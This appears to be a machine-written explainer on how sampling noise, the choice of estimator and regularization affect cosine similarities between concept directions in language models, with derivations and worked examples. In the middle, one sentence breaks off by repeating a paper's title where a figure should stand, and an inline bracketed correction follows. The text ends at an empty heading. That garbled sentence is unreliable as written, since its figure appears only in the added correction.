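# Estimation error in the cosine similarity between concept directions

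## What a concept direction is and why its cosine is an estimate

A concept direction is a unit vector that researchers take to represent a concept, such as positive versus negative sentiment, inside a language model. As the model processes text, it computes internal states, which are long lists of numbers, and many concepts seem to correspond to a fixed direction in the space of these lists. Projecting an internal state onto a direction measures how strongly the concept is present, which is a form of probing. Adding the direction to the state pushes the output towards the concept, which is called steering. Researchers also compare directions between concepts, models or depths within one model, usually by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

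Researchers estimate a concept direction from a limited set of example texts, using one of several methods. Other texts or another method would have given a different vector, so the cosine between two such vectors is also an estimate. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, concludes that a similarity between two estimated quantities is a random variable whose expected value depends on sampling noise, so a reader cannot interpret a cosine without knowing the sample size and the underlying geometry.

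### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B and 36 in Qwen3-8B. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector of $d$ numbers called the activation. The dimension $d$ is 1,536 in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B.

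Concept directions usually come from activations of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described transformers in this way, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the step from one layer to the next as

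$$h_\ell(x) = h_{\ell-1}(x) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell(x)).$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation after layer $\ell$ on input $x$. The attention part brings in information from other token positions, the MLP part (a small network inside the layer) transforms each position separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention adds its output. The activation at layer 20 is therefore the activation at layer 10 plus everything that layers 11 to 20 added.

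The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a direction in this space can stand for a concept. Its weaker form, which covers only some concepts, has better evidence. Even where the hypothesis works, a direction may not capture everything about how the model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but this does not show that the direction is the only structure in the model that represents refusal, or that it describes refusal completely.

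### Contrast examples

To find a direction, researchers collect texts that differ in the concept and as little as possible in anything else. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) used pairs of messages on a shared topic, one pleased and one annoyed. For example, a customer might be delighted in one message that a parcel came early and complain in the other that a parcel came late. Each of their data sets holds 100 such pairs, four on each of 25 topics. Both messages in this example are about parcels, so subtracting one message's activation from the other's largely removes the parcel's contribution. The difference in mood remains, along with any other differences between the messages. Annoyed messages may be longer, for instance, or contain more negations.

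A researcher must also decide where to read the activation, since every token has its own. Some take the last token of the message and others average over all tokens. The researcher must also choose an opposite for the concept, because contrasting "pleased" with "annoyed" can give a different direction from contrasting it with "indifferent". *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026), which builds directions for 1,036 concepts from machine-written stories, therefore defines each direction by the pair of concept and opposite, never by the concept alone.

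Very different directions can fit the same label, such as "risk-taking direction". Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, extracted directions for risk-taking in nine ways, including from descriptions of daring people, from instructions to take risks, and from the model's own choices in a card game and a balloon game. The directions that changed how the model described itself were nearly perpendicular to those that changed how it played.

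### Three estimators

Suppose a researcher has run the pleased and annoyed messages through a model and stored one activation per message at one layer. Researchers commonly use three methods to turn these activations into a direction. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) describes all three.

The *difference of means* subtracts the average activation of the annoyed messages, $\bar h_-$, from that of the pleased ones, $\bar h_+$:

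$$\hat v_{\mathrm{DM}} = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-.$$

Dividing the result by its own length gives the unit vector.

A *logistic probe* is a linear classifier. It assigns each message a probability of being pleased, $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means choosing the weight vector $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize the classification loss on the $N$ stored activations, usually with a penalty on large weights:

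$$(\hat w, \hat b) = \arg\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i (w\cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

with $y_i = 1$ for a pleased message and $-1$ for an annoyed one. The fitted $\hat w$ is the direction. The last term is the ridge penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

*Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) starts from the difference of means and multiplies it by the inverse of the within-class covariance $\hat\Sigma$:

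$$\hat w_{\mathrm{LDA}} = \hat\Sigma^{-1}(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-).$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ measures how the activations of pleased and annoyed messages scatter around their respective averages. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the components along which messages of the same mood vary a lot and enlarges those along which they vary little. If the scatter were equal in all directions, LDA and the difference of means would give the same direction, as *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) notes. When there are fewer messages than dimensions, $\hat\Sigma$ has no inverse, and researchers commonly add a ridge term here too, replacing $\hat\Sigma$ with $\hat\Sigma + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

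### The cosine

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The vectors $u = (2, 1, 0)$ and $v = (2, 0, 1)$ have inner product $2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 1 = 4$. Each has length $\sqrt 5$, so their cosine is $4/5 = 0.8$, an angle of about 37 degrees. Doubling either vector doesn't change the cosine, because length cancels. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular, and −1 means opposite. Some researchers report only the absolute value because the sign depends on which pole of each concept they call positive.

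In thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between random directions averages 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, which *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) puts at 0.016 to 0.020 for models with $d$ between 2,560 and 4,096. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore at least fifteen standard deviations from 0. This makes it easy to show that two directions have something in common, using only $d$ to set the baseline. It is harder to show that they are the same, because even when the underlying directions are identical, the expected cosine between their estimates is less than 1 and can't be calculated from $d$ alone.

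### True direction, target direction and estimate

Three different objects go by the name "the sentiment direction", and much confusion about cosines comes from sliding between them.

The true direction is the one along which the model itself encodes the concept, if one exists. Calling a direction the true one is a claim about the model, which researchers usually support with experiments such as steering.

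An estimator's target direction is the direction it would return with unlimited data from a given source of texts. For the difference of means, the target is the true mean difference $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages over all the pleased and annoyed messages, respectively, that the source could produce.

The estimate is the vector that a researcher actually has, computed from, say, 100 pairs.

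Statisticians have long made the same separation. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021) recommends that social scientists state the quantity their theory concerns, then the quantity that data could reveal, and only then start estimating. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, show that the target stays well defined even when the fitted model is wrong: a straight line fitted to a curved relation still estimates the best straight line for the whole population. But that best line depends on where the population's inputs fall. In their example, income rises with education along the same curve for men and women, but if the two groups differ in education, straight-line fits give them different slopes. Similarly, two sources of prompts can have different target directions in the same model.

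More data moves the estimate towards the target and does nothing about the distance between the target and the true direction. Said and colleagues came across a stark case in one model's activations for Yoruba text, averaged over tokens. At one layer, directions from separate groups of topics agreed with a cosine of 0.943, which looks like an excellent measurement. The same direction had a cosine of 0.997, in absolute value, with a direction that separates long messages from short ones. The procedure was reproducing message length, and another thousand pairs with the same imbalance would have reproduced it even more exactly. The choice of estimator moves the target as well, since the three formulas weigh the scatter of the activations differently. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a paper on conflicting instructions, reports a mean absolute cosine of *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026)

 

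[Correction: the sentence above repeats the title by mistake. It should read: "*How Language Models Choose Sides*, a paper on conflicting instructions, reports a mean absolute cosine of only 0.069 between the difference-of-means and logistic directions from the same activations."]

### Two laboratories, one model

Suppose two laboratories compare pleased and annoyed messages in the same model, at the same layer, using the difference of means, but each writes its own messages. The true mean difference is $(2, 0, 0)$. In the first laboratory, the pleased messages happen to mention food a little more often than the annoyed ones, which adds an error of $(0, 1, 0)$. In the second, they happen to be more formal, which adds $(0, 0, 1)$. The two estimates are therefore $(2,1,0)$ and $(2,0,1)$, the vectors from the worked example, and their cosine is 0.8.

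The model is the same for both estimates. Each has a cosine of 0.89 with the true mean difference, but their cosine with each other is lower because both contain error. Perpendicular errors are a realistic assumption, because independent errors in thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular, as random directions are.

Scherbakov and colleagues ran essentially this experiment. Two directions computed from separate sets of eight stories per pole had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model, while directions from halves of the full set of 1,000 had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995. Even the directions from eight stories per pole sorted new stories well, so a direction can classify well without being reproducible.

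More examples do not always help this much. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, built emotion directions in the speech model Moshi from recordings of ten speakers, and compared directions from one half of the speakers with directions from the other half. The cosine between the two halves' directions was 0.65 for "angry" and 0.60 for "happy". There were 800 clips per emotion but only five speakers in each half, and more clips of the same five people would not remove the peculiarities of their voices. Comparing the halves also helps in interpreting cosines between different emotions. The cosine between "happy" and "surprise" was 0.59, which looks moderate on its own but is nearly as high as the 0.60 between the two "happy" directions.

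### A cosine of 0.3 between two layers

Suppose one laboratory computes the sentiment direction at layers 10 and 20 and finds a cosine of 0.3 between them. The two directions can be compared because both layers add to the same residual stream, so their directions lie in one space. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, found a similar mean absolute cosine of 0.285, over 493 combinations of model and concept, between directions at the start and end of the stretch of layers in which a concept takes shape. Henry attributes the drop to the representation, citing a reference value of 0.970 for estimation noise. He also cautions that "rotation" here means a difference between separate estimates, made at each layer from the same pairs, and not the observed turning of a single vector.

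The representation may have changed between layers 10 and 20. The mean difference at layer 20 equals the mean difference at layer 10 plus the mean difference in what the intervening layers added. If that addition is perpendicular to the layer 10 difference and three times as long, the cosine between the layer 10 and layer 20 differences is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, even though the layer 20 difference still contains all of the layer 10 difference.

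But the two estimates may be noisy, as in the two laboratories, or the estimator may have behaved differently at the two depths. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fitted a logistic probe at each layer with the same fixed penalty $\lambda$, a common and sensible-looking choice. But the scale and scatter of activations can differ between layers, so the same $\lambda$ may not have the same effect at each.

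Sampling noise, the choice of estimator, and regularization (the strength of the ridge penalty) can thus each change a measured cosine even when the model's representation stays the same. They can act together, and one may raise the cosine while another lowers it. If a laboratory uses the same messages at both layers, its estimates for layers 10 and 20 share some sampling errors, which can make the two directions look more alike than they are.

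## How finite samples lower the cosine between difference-of-means directions

Sampling noise lowers the cosine between two difference-of-means directions by a calculable amount, which depends on how long the errors are relative to the true mean difference. In the example of the two laboratories, the errors were perpendicular to each other and to the true difference, and each was half as long as that difference, so the cosine fell from 1 to 0.8. Random errors in thousands of dimensions have the same effect on average.

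### From noisy estimates to a lower cosine

Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the true mean differences that a researcher wants to compare. They may belong to two concepts, two models or two layers. Each estimate is a true difference plus an error:

$$\hat v_1 = \delta_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad \hat v_2 = \delta_2 + \varepsilon_2.$$

The errors in the two estimates average to zero over repeated draws of example texts. Suppose they are also independent, as they are when the estimates come from separate texts.

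Noise affects the inner product in a cosine and the two lengths differently. Multiplying out the inner product gives four terms:

$$\hat v_1\cdot\hat v_2 = \delta_1\cdot\delta_2 + \delta_1\cdot\varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_1\cdot\delta_2 + \varepsilon_1\cdot\varepsilon_2.$$

The last three terms average to zero because each contains an error that is equally likely to raise or lower the product. The expected inner product is therefore $\delta_1\cdot\delta_2$, the same as without noise.

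The squared length of an estimate behaves differently. Multiplying $\hat v_1$ by itself produces the term $\varepsilon_1\cdot\varepsilon_1$, which is a sum of squares and can't average to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat v_1\rVert^2 = \lVert\delta_1\rVert^2 + V_1, \qquad V_1 = \mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon_1\rVert^2.$$

$V_1$ is the sum of the error's variances over all $d$ coordinates, which equals the trace of the estimate's covariance matrix.

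So noise lengthens both vectors and leaves their expected inner product alone. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat v_1,\hat v_2)] \approx \cos(\delta_1,\delta_2)\,\sqrt{R_1R_2}, \qquad R = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2+V}.$$

$R$ is the reliability of an estimate, the share of its expected squared length that comes from the true difference. The lowering of the cosine is called attenuation. In the early twentieth century, psychologists worked out the same effect for correlations between noisy measurements, and Varshney presents the formula as the vector form of their argument.

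If both estimates have a reliability of 0.8, then on average a true cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.4, −0.5 becomes −0.4, and 0 stays at 0. Independent errors thus shrink the cosine towards zero on average and do not create similarity. Errors that the two estimates share can create similarity, because their product does not average to zero.

When two independent estimates have the same true direction, their expected cosine is $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$, or $R$ if both are equally reliable. This value is the noise ceiling. Varshney calls it the noise floor because a cosine below it suggests that the true directions differ.

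The cosine between an estimate and its own true difference involves only one noisy vector, so it is about $\sqrt R$, which is higher than $R$. This helps explain how an irreproducible direction can still classify well. For instance, the eight-story directions of Scherbakov and colleagues had cosines with each other as low as 0.39. An $R$ of 0.39 implies a cosine of about 0.62 with the true difference, so projecting new stories onto such a direction preserves about 62% of the distance between the two class averages, which can be enough to tell the classes apart.

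The formula's one approximation is to replace the average of a ratio with the ratio of the averages. This is accurate when the lengths of the estimates vary little from one draw to the next, which is usually true in high dimensions because each length sums over many coordinates.

### Sample size, dimension and separation

For the difference of means, $V$ follows from the familiar rule that the variance of an average is the variance of one observation divided by the number of observations. If the two classes have $n_+$ and $n_-$ independent examples and covariances $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$, then

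$$V = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+}{n_+} + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-}{n_-}.$$

With $n$ examples in each class and the same covariance $\Sigma$ in both, this becomes $V = 2d\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2 = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma/d$ is the average within-class variance per coordinate. Let $\rho = \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$ be the class separation, the distance between the two means in within-class standard deviations. The reliability then depends on a single number:

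$$R = \frac{1}{1+2/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}.$$

Two directions from independent samples of $n$ examples per class therefore have a cosine of about $1/(1+2/\kappa)$. Researchers often have only one sample and compare its two halves. Each half contains $n/2$ examples per class, which doubles the noise variance, so the expected cosine between halves is $1/(1+4/\kappa)$. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this half-sample cosine into the full-sample one.

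If $n = 512$, $d = 4096$ and $\rho = 10$, then $\kappa = 512\times100/4096 = 12.5$, which gives a cosine of 0.758 between directions from two half-samples and 0.862 between directions from two independent full samples. Measured in within-class standard deviations, the true difference is about $10/\sqrt{4096} = 0.156$ per coordinate and the error is about $\sqrt{2/512} = 0.0625$. Across all 4,096 coordinates, these small errors add up to a vector of length $0.0625\times64 = 4$, compared with 10 for the true difference, so the reliability is $100/(100+16) = 0.862$.

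The closer the cosine is to 1, the more prompts it takes to raise it further. In this example, two independent samples would each need about 1,560 prompts per class for the cosine between their directions to reach 0.95, and about 8,110 for it to reach 0.99.

Wider models don't necessarily have noisier directions, despite the $d$ in the denominator, because $\rho$ grows too if they place the classes further apart. Varshney therefore prefers to compare models by $\rho/\sqrt d$, the separation per dimension, which determines $\kappa = n(\rho/\sqrt d)^2$ for a given $n$.

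Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, confirm that $V$ shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size. They studied a common design in computer vision that contrasts a small fixed set of concept images (striped textures, say) with $N$ random images. They proved that the total variance falls as $1/N$ for the difference of means and several other estimators, and found roughly the same decline in experiments on images, text and tables. Their variance covers only the choice of random examples. The error from the concept examples is the same in every run, so repeated runs can agree closely on a direction that is still inaccurate. A typical concept in the image collection they discuss has about 50 examples. If one class has 50 examples and both classes have similar scatter, $V$ can't fall below its value for 100 examples in each class, however many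 examples the other class has.

The formula assumes independent examples, so for Kuli's speech recordings the relevant $n$ is much closer to the number of speakers than to the number of clips. Matched pairs reduce the estimation error, because subtraction removes the variation that the two texts share. In the formula, the variance of the paired activation differences then replaces the sum of the two class variances.

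When Scherbakov and colleagues sampled the two poles independently, directions from 128 stories per pole had a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 with each other. Extrapolating with the formula gives about 0.975 to 0.981 for 500 stories. When they kept each story with its counterpart from the same premise, directions from 500 stories had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995. Matching the stories thus removed about three quarters of the noise, as much as using four times as many stories would.

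### Simulated tests

Varshney tested the half-sample formula on simulated activations drawn from two normal distributions with equal variance in every dimension. Varshney ran 300 repetitions of each of eleven settings, with widths from 64 to 4,096 and $\kappa$ from 0.77 to 627. The largest gap between the formula and the simulated average was 0.0015, at the lowest $\kappa$.

The average cosine depends only on $\kappa$, as two of the settings show. Both have 4,096 dimensions and a $\kappa$ of 12.5, but one has 512 examples per class and a separation of 10, while the other has 2,048 examples per class and a separation of 5. Their average cosines were 0.7579 and 0.7577, against a prediction of 0.7576.

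These simulations check the step of approximating the average of a ratio by the ratio of the averages. They can't show that the formula is accurate for real activations, which vary much more along some directions than others.

### Why unequal variances cancel in the average but not in the spread

The derivation does not require equal variances across dimensions. $V$ is a sum over all dimensions, so ten units of variance in one dimension lengthen an estimate, on average, as much as one unit in each of ten dimensions. If $\sigma^2$ is the average variance over all coordinates, then $d\sigma^2$ equals the trace whatever the shape of the scatter, and the formula for the expected cosine still holds to a first approximation.

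The spread around that average depends on how many dimensions the noise occupies. If all the noise lies in one dimension, the errors of two estimates always point in the same direction or in opposite directions. Their inner product still averages to zero because large positive and negative values balance, but any particular pair of estimates may look much more or less alike than expected. If the same amount of noise is spread evenly over thousands of dimensions, the two errors are nearly perpendicular every time.

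The relevant quantity is an effective number of dimensions. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, uses the participation ratio, a standard measure computed from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of a covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions:

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

$D$ equals $d$ when all variances are equal and 1 when all the variance lies along one direction. The cosine between two independent errors has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt D$. When the variances are equal, this is about $1/\sqrt d$, the same as for random directions.

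Varshney's simulations illustrate this effect, even though they used equal variances throughout. One setting had 2,304 dimensions and a $\kappa$ of 0.89, and another had 64 dimensions and a $\kappa$ of 0.77. Their average cosines were similar, at 0.18 and 0.16. But the standard deviation across repetitions was 0.020 with 2,304 dimensions and 0.122 with 64, a ratio of about six, which matches $\sqrt{2304/64} = 6$.

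Real activations can occupy few effective dimensions. In 12-layer transformers of width 768, Oskin measured a participation ratio of about ten in the middle of the network and seventy or more at the last layer. With $D = 10$, the cosine between two independent errors would have a standard deviation of about 0.32, compared with 0.036 if all 768 dimensions varied equally. However, Oskin measured how activations vary across ordinary text, and they may vary along more or fewer dimensions within the classes of a particular contrast.

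The effect was milder in a direct measurement on a larger model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) examines the vectors that layers add to the residual stream of a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions and finds them concentrated in roughly 500 to 800 dimensions. Cosines between the contributions of adjacent layers at different tokens averaged −0.004, so the concentration did not shift the mean away from zero. Their standard deviation was 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected if all dimensions had equal variance.

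The spread also depends on the direction of the noise, because noise along the true difference mostly changes an estimate's length, while noise perpendicular to it changes the estimate's direction. Two contrasts with the same $\kappa$ can therefore have the same expected cosine but very different spreads around it. When $D$ is very small, the estimates' lengths vary so much that the formula for the expected cosine also becomes less accurate.

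### Measuring the separation

The formula is of little use without a value for $\rho$. With 512 examples per class and 4,096 dimensions, the expected cosine between directions estimated from half-samples would be 0.03 for a separation of 1 and 0.99 for a separation of 61, and a researcher can't tell by intuition which is more realistic.

The obvious estimate of $\rho$ is the length of the measured mean difference divided by the within-class standard deviation. It is too large, because noise lengthens the measured difference. Subtracting the expected noise from the squared length corrects this:

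$$\hat\delta^2 = \lVert\hat v\rVert^2 - d\hat\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right), \qquad \hat\rho = \frac{\hat\delta}{\hat\sigma}.$$

Varshney checked the correction on simulated data with 2,048 dimensions and 256 examples per class, where noise adds $2d/n = 16$ to the squared separation. With a true separation of 3, the uncorrected estimate should be $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. The simulation gave 5.00 without the correction and 2.99 with it. With a true separation of 0.5, the uncorrected estimate was 4.03, so a sixfold difference in true separation changed the uncorrected estimate by a factor of only about 1.24.

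At that weak separation, the corrected estimate averaged 0.44, slightly too low. In 31% of repetitions the subtraction gave a negative squared length, which Varshney set to zero. Frequent zeros mean that the sample is too small to measure the separation, and probably too small to give a usable direction.

Varshney then measured the separation between harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless instructions from Alpaca in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 prompts per class. For comparison with the formula, Varshney also repeatedly split the prompts into halves, computed a direction from each half, and took the cosine between the two.

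| Layer | ρ | κ | Predicted half-sample cosine | Measured half-sample cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.3 | 196 | 0.9800 | 0.9808 |
| 8 | 33.5 | 188 | 0.9791 | 0.9799 |
| 12 | 32.9 | 180 | 0.9783 | 0.9790 |
| 16 | 61.3 | 627 | 0.9937 | 0.9939 |
| 20 | 59.0 | 581 | 0.9932 | 0.9935 |
| 24 | 56.1 | 525 | 0.9924 | 0.9928 |

The prediction and measurement agree to within 0.0008 at every layer. This is good evidence that the formula works on real activations. It doesn't show whether their variances are equal across dimensions, because the estimate of $\sigma^2$ already averages over them. It also doesn't test the formula hard at low reliability, since every $\kappa$ here is large.

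The data from Scherbakov and colleagues provide a harder test. They measured cosines of 0.39 to 0.47 with eight stories per pole, which correspond to a $\kappa$ of about 1.3 to 1.8. Multiplying $\kappa$ by 16 for 128 stories per pole gives predicted cosines of 0.91 to 0.93, the same range they measured.

The values from 0.978 to 0.994 in Varshney are cosines between directions estimated from two halves of the data, each with 128 prompts per class. Varshney describes them as the agreement between two independent runs of the estimator, but directions from two independent sets of 256 prompts per class would have a cosine of about 0.989 to 0.997.

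$\rho$ measures the separation between the two class means in units of the average standard deviation over all dimensions. The scatter along the line between the means can be much larger than this average, so a $\rho$ of 61 doesn't mean that the classes lie 61 standard deviations apart along that line. A large $\rho$ makes the direction reproducible but doesn't guarantee that it sorts prompts well, because that depends on the scatter along the line.

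The separation also depends on the prompts as much as on the concept. In an early version of the experiment, some Alpaca instructions, such as "Summarize the given passage.", were missing the passages they referred to. Repairing them lowered $\rho$ from 40.9 to 34.3 at layer 4 but raised it from 52.5 to 56.1 at layer 24. Varshney had expected the defect to lower the separation at every layer. At layer 4 the repair reduced $\kappa$ by about 30%, with the same model and the same number of prompts.

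### Subtler concepts

Harmful and harmless prompts are an easy contrast. They differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness, and all of these differences lengthen the mean difference. Other contrasts are much less separated. Because a cosine between independent samples determines $\kappa$, the published agreement figures make a rough comparison possible, rescaled here to 256 examples per class:

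| Contrast | κ at 256 per class | Expected cosine between two independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts (Varshney) | 180–627 | 0.989–0.997 |
| Typical concept in machine-written stories (Scherbakov and colleagues) | 41–57 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Pleased and annoyed messages, English (Said and colleagues) | 48–114 | 0.96–0.98 |
| The same, Hausa | 24–55 | 0.92–0.96 |
| The same, Yoruba | 2–11 | 0.49–0.85 |

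The rows for pleased and annoyed messages come from splits of 28 and 32 pairs, with activations read at the last token. Said and colleagues measured cosines of 0.737–0.870 in English, 0.589–0.762 in Hausa and 0.101–0.399 in Yoruba, depending on the model. They chose the layer with the best agreement on a separate set of topics, so agreement might well be lower at other layers. The rescaling assumes that additional pairs would cover new topics in the same way as the existing ones, and the values of $\kappa$ include any benefit from the pairing.

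A cosine of 0.101 between two equally noisy estimates of the same direction means that about 90% of each estimate's squared length is noise. Raising the cosine to 0.9 for the Yoruba directions would require roughly 400 to 2,400 pairs in each sample, depending on the model.

Even within a single language and procedure, some concepts converge more slowly than others. Among the 1,036 contrasts that Scherbakov and colleagues built, truthfulness against lying, loyalty against betrayal, and goal alignment against goal misgeneralization (pursuing a goal other than the intended one) were in the slowest 5% to converge in every model. Contrasts whose two poles use similar words tended to converge more slowly. This is a problem for safety research because many of its interesting distinctions concern the intention behind a text more than its vocabulary. The ranking of concepts by convergence speed was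 very similar across the three models, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96, so slow convergence seems to depend largely on the contrast and its stories.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar range across 36 behaviour data sets in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The activations of positive and negative examples formed separate clusters along the difference of means for some behaviours and overlapped considerably for others. Directions for the hardest behaviours to steer generally needed more examples to stabilise.

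Braun measured convergence by comparing the direction from a subset of pairs with the direction from all 500, and most data sets exceeded a cosine of 0.9 with 100 pairs. This comparison makes the directions look more reproducible than they are, because the 100 pairs are also among the 500 and the two estimates share part of their error. If $R_n$ is the expected cosine between directions from two separate sets of $n$ pairs, the expected cosine in Braun's design is $\sqrt{R_{100}/R_{500}}$. A value of 0.9 therefore corresponds to an $R_{100}$ of about 0.76.

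### Placing a published cosine of 0.996

Varshney's motivating example comes from research on quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) compared the refusal direction of Llama-2-7B before and after quantization. They found a cosine of 0.996 for each of the two quantization methods they tested and concluded that quantized models keep the original refusal mechanism.

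Varshney argues that a cosine of 0.996 can't be interpreted as preservation without knowing the number of prompts, which Varshney says was not reported. To show the effect of prompt count, Varshney applied the separation measured in Qwen to the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B in two ways. Keeping $\rho$ at 61.3 gives expected half-sample cosines of 0.983 for 256 prompts per class and 0.996 for 1,024. Keeping the separation per dimension constant raises $\rho$ to about 100 and gives 0.994 for 256 prompts and 0.997 for 512. Under the second assumption, a cosine of 0.996 would not exceed the noise ceiling with 512 or more prompts per class.

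Chhabra and Khalili state in their data description that they used 128 prompts per class to compute the direction. At that size, Varshney's half-sample formula gives 0.967 under the first assumption and 0.987 under the second. The formula for two full samples better fits a comparison between directions that each use all 128 prompts, and it gives 0.983 and 0.994. The published value of 0.996 is higher than all four.

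That still does not show that quantization left the direction unchanged. The separation comes from another model with other prompts. More importantly, all four values are calculated for independent errors, and Chhabra and Khalili used the same prompt collections for the original and the quantized model. The two directions therefore share much of their sampling error, so their cosine should exceed the value for independent samples even if quantization turned the direction slightly. Quantization may also make the estimate noisier, which is why Varshney's test takes its reference value from splits made within the quantized model.

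The formula is more informative about the low cosines in the same study. For Llama-2-7B models compressed by pruning, which sets some weights to zero, Chhabra and Khalili report cosines of 0.337 to 0.539 with the original direction. If the original direction has a reliability of 0.98, noise alone could produce 0.337 only if the pruned model's direction had a reliability of about 0.12, meaning that 88% of its squared length was noise. Reliability that low is conceivable in a damaged model, but a simpler contributor is that these cosines compare directions from different places in the network. Chhabra and Khalili selected the most effective layer and token position separately for each model. The token position changed for all three pruned Llama-2-7B models, and the layer changed for two of them. Directions from different places could differ even in an uncompressed model with unlimited data.

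## What difference of means, LDA and logistic regression each estimate

The difference of means, LDA and a logistic probe can return different directions even with unlimited data from the same model and layer, because each estimates its own target direction.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, and that pleased messages exceed annoyed ones by 1 on average in each. The true mean difference is then $\delta = (1, 1)$. Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 9, and the two are uncorrelated. The difference of means returns $(1, 1)$. LDA divides each component by its variance and returns

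$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = (1,\ 1/9).$$

The cosine between the two directions is

$$\frac{1 + 1/9}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1 + 1/81}} \approx 0.78,$$

an angle of about 39 degrees. Neither vector contains any sampling error, so further data would not bring them closer together.

Putting only a small weight on the noisier second coordinate improves classification. The two class averages are 1.05 within-class standard deviations apart along the LDA direction, but only 0.63 apart along the mean difference. If the activations are normally distributed, a cutoff midway between the averages classifies 70% of messages correctly along the LDA direction and 62% along the mean difference.

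The choice of estimator can affect a comparison between layers. With the same numbers as before, suppose the mean difference is $(1, 1)$ at both layer 10 and layer 20, but the variance of the second coordinate grows from 1 to 9. The cosine between the two layers is then 1 for the difference of means and 0.78 for LDA. The LDA cosine is lower because the activations scatter more widely at layer 20, even though the shift that goes with the concept is the same at both layers.

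### When the targets coincide

LDA and the difference of means estimate the same direction when $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is a multiple of $\delta$, that is, when $\delta$ is an eigenvector of the within-class covariance. This always holds when the variance is equal in all directions, but it can also hold when the variances are very unequal. In the example, a mean difference of $(1, 0)$ would give the LDA direction $(1, 0)$.

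In all other cases the cosine between the targets is below 1, and the spread of the variances limits how low it can go. If $c$ is the ratio of the largest variance along any direction to the smallest, a standard result in linear algebra gives

$$\cos(\delta,\ \Sigma^{-1}\delta) \ \ge\ \frac{2\sqrt{c}}{1+c}.$$

For $c = 9$ the minimum cosine is 0.6, which the mean difference $(1, 3)$ attains. For $c = 1000$ the minimum is 0.06, so two error-free directions for the same concept can be almost perpendicular. They can't be exactly perpendicular or opposed, because multiplying a vector by an inverse covariance always turns it by less than 90 degrees.

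A logistic probe often has the same target as LDA. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the log odds that a message is pleased are a linear function of its activation:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{pleased}\mid h)}{P(\text{annoyed}\mid h)} = (\Sigma^{-1}\delta)\cdot h + \text{constant}.$$

A logistic probe models these log odds as $w\cdot h + b$, so without a penalty and with unlimited data its weight vector is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Real classes may have different covariances or non-Gaussian shapes, in which case the log odds are nonlinear in $h$. The probe's weights still converge to a fixed vector as the data grows, but its direction may differ from the LDA direction. LDA uses only the class means and the covariance, whereas a logistic fit depends most on examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

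### How activations shift and how to read them

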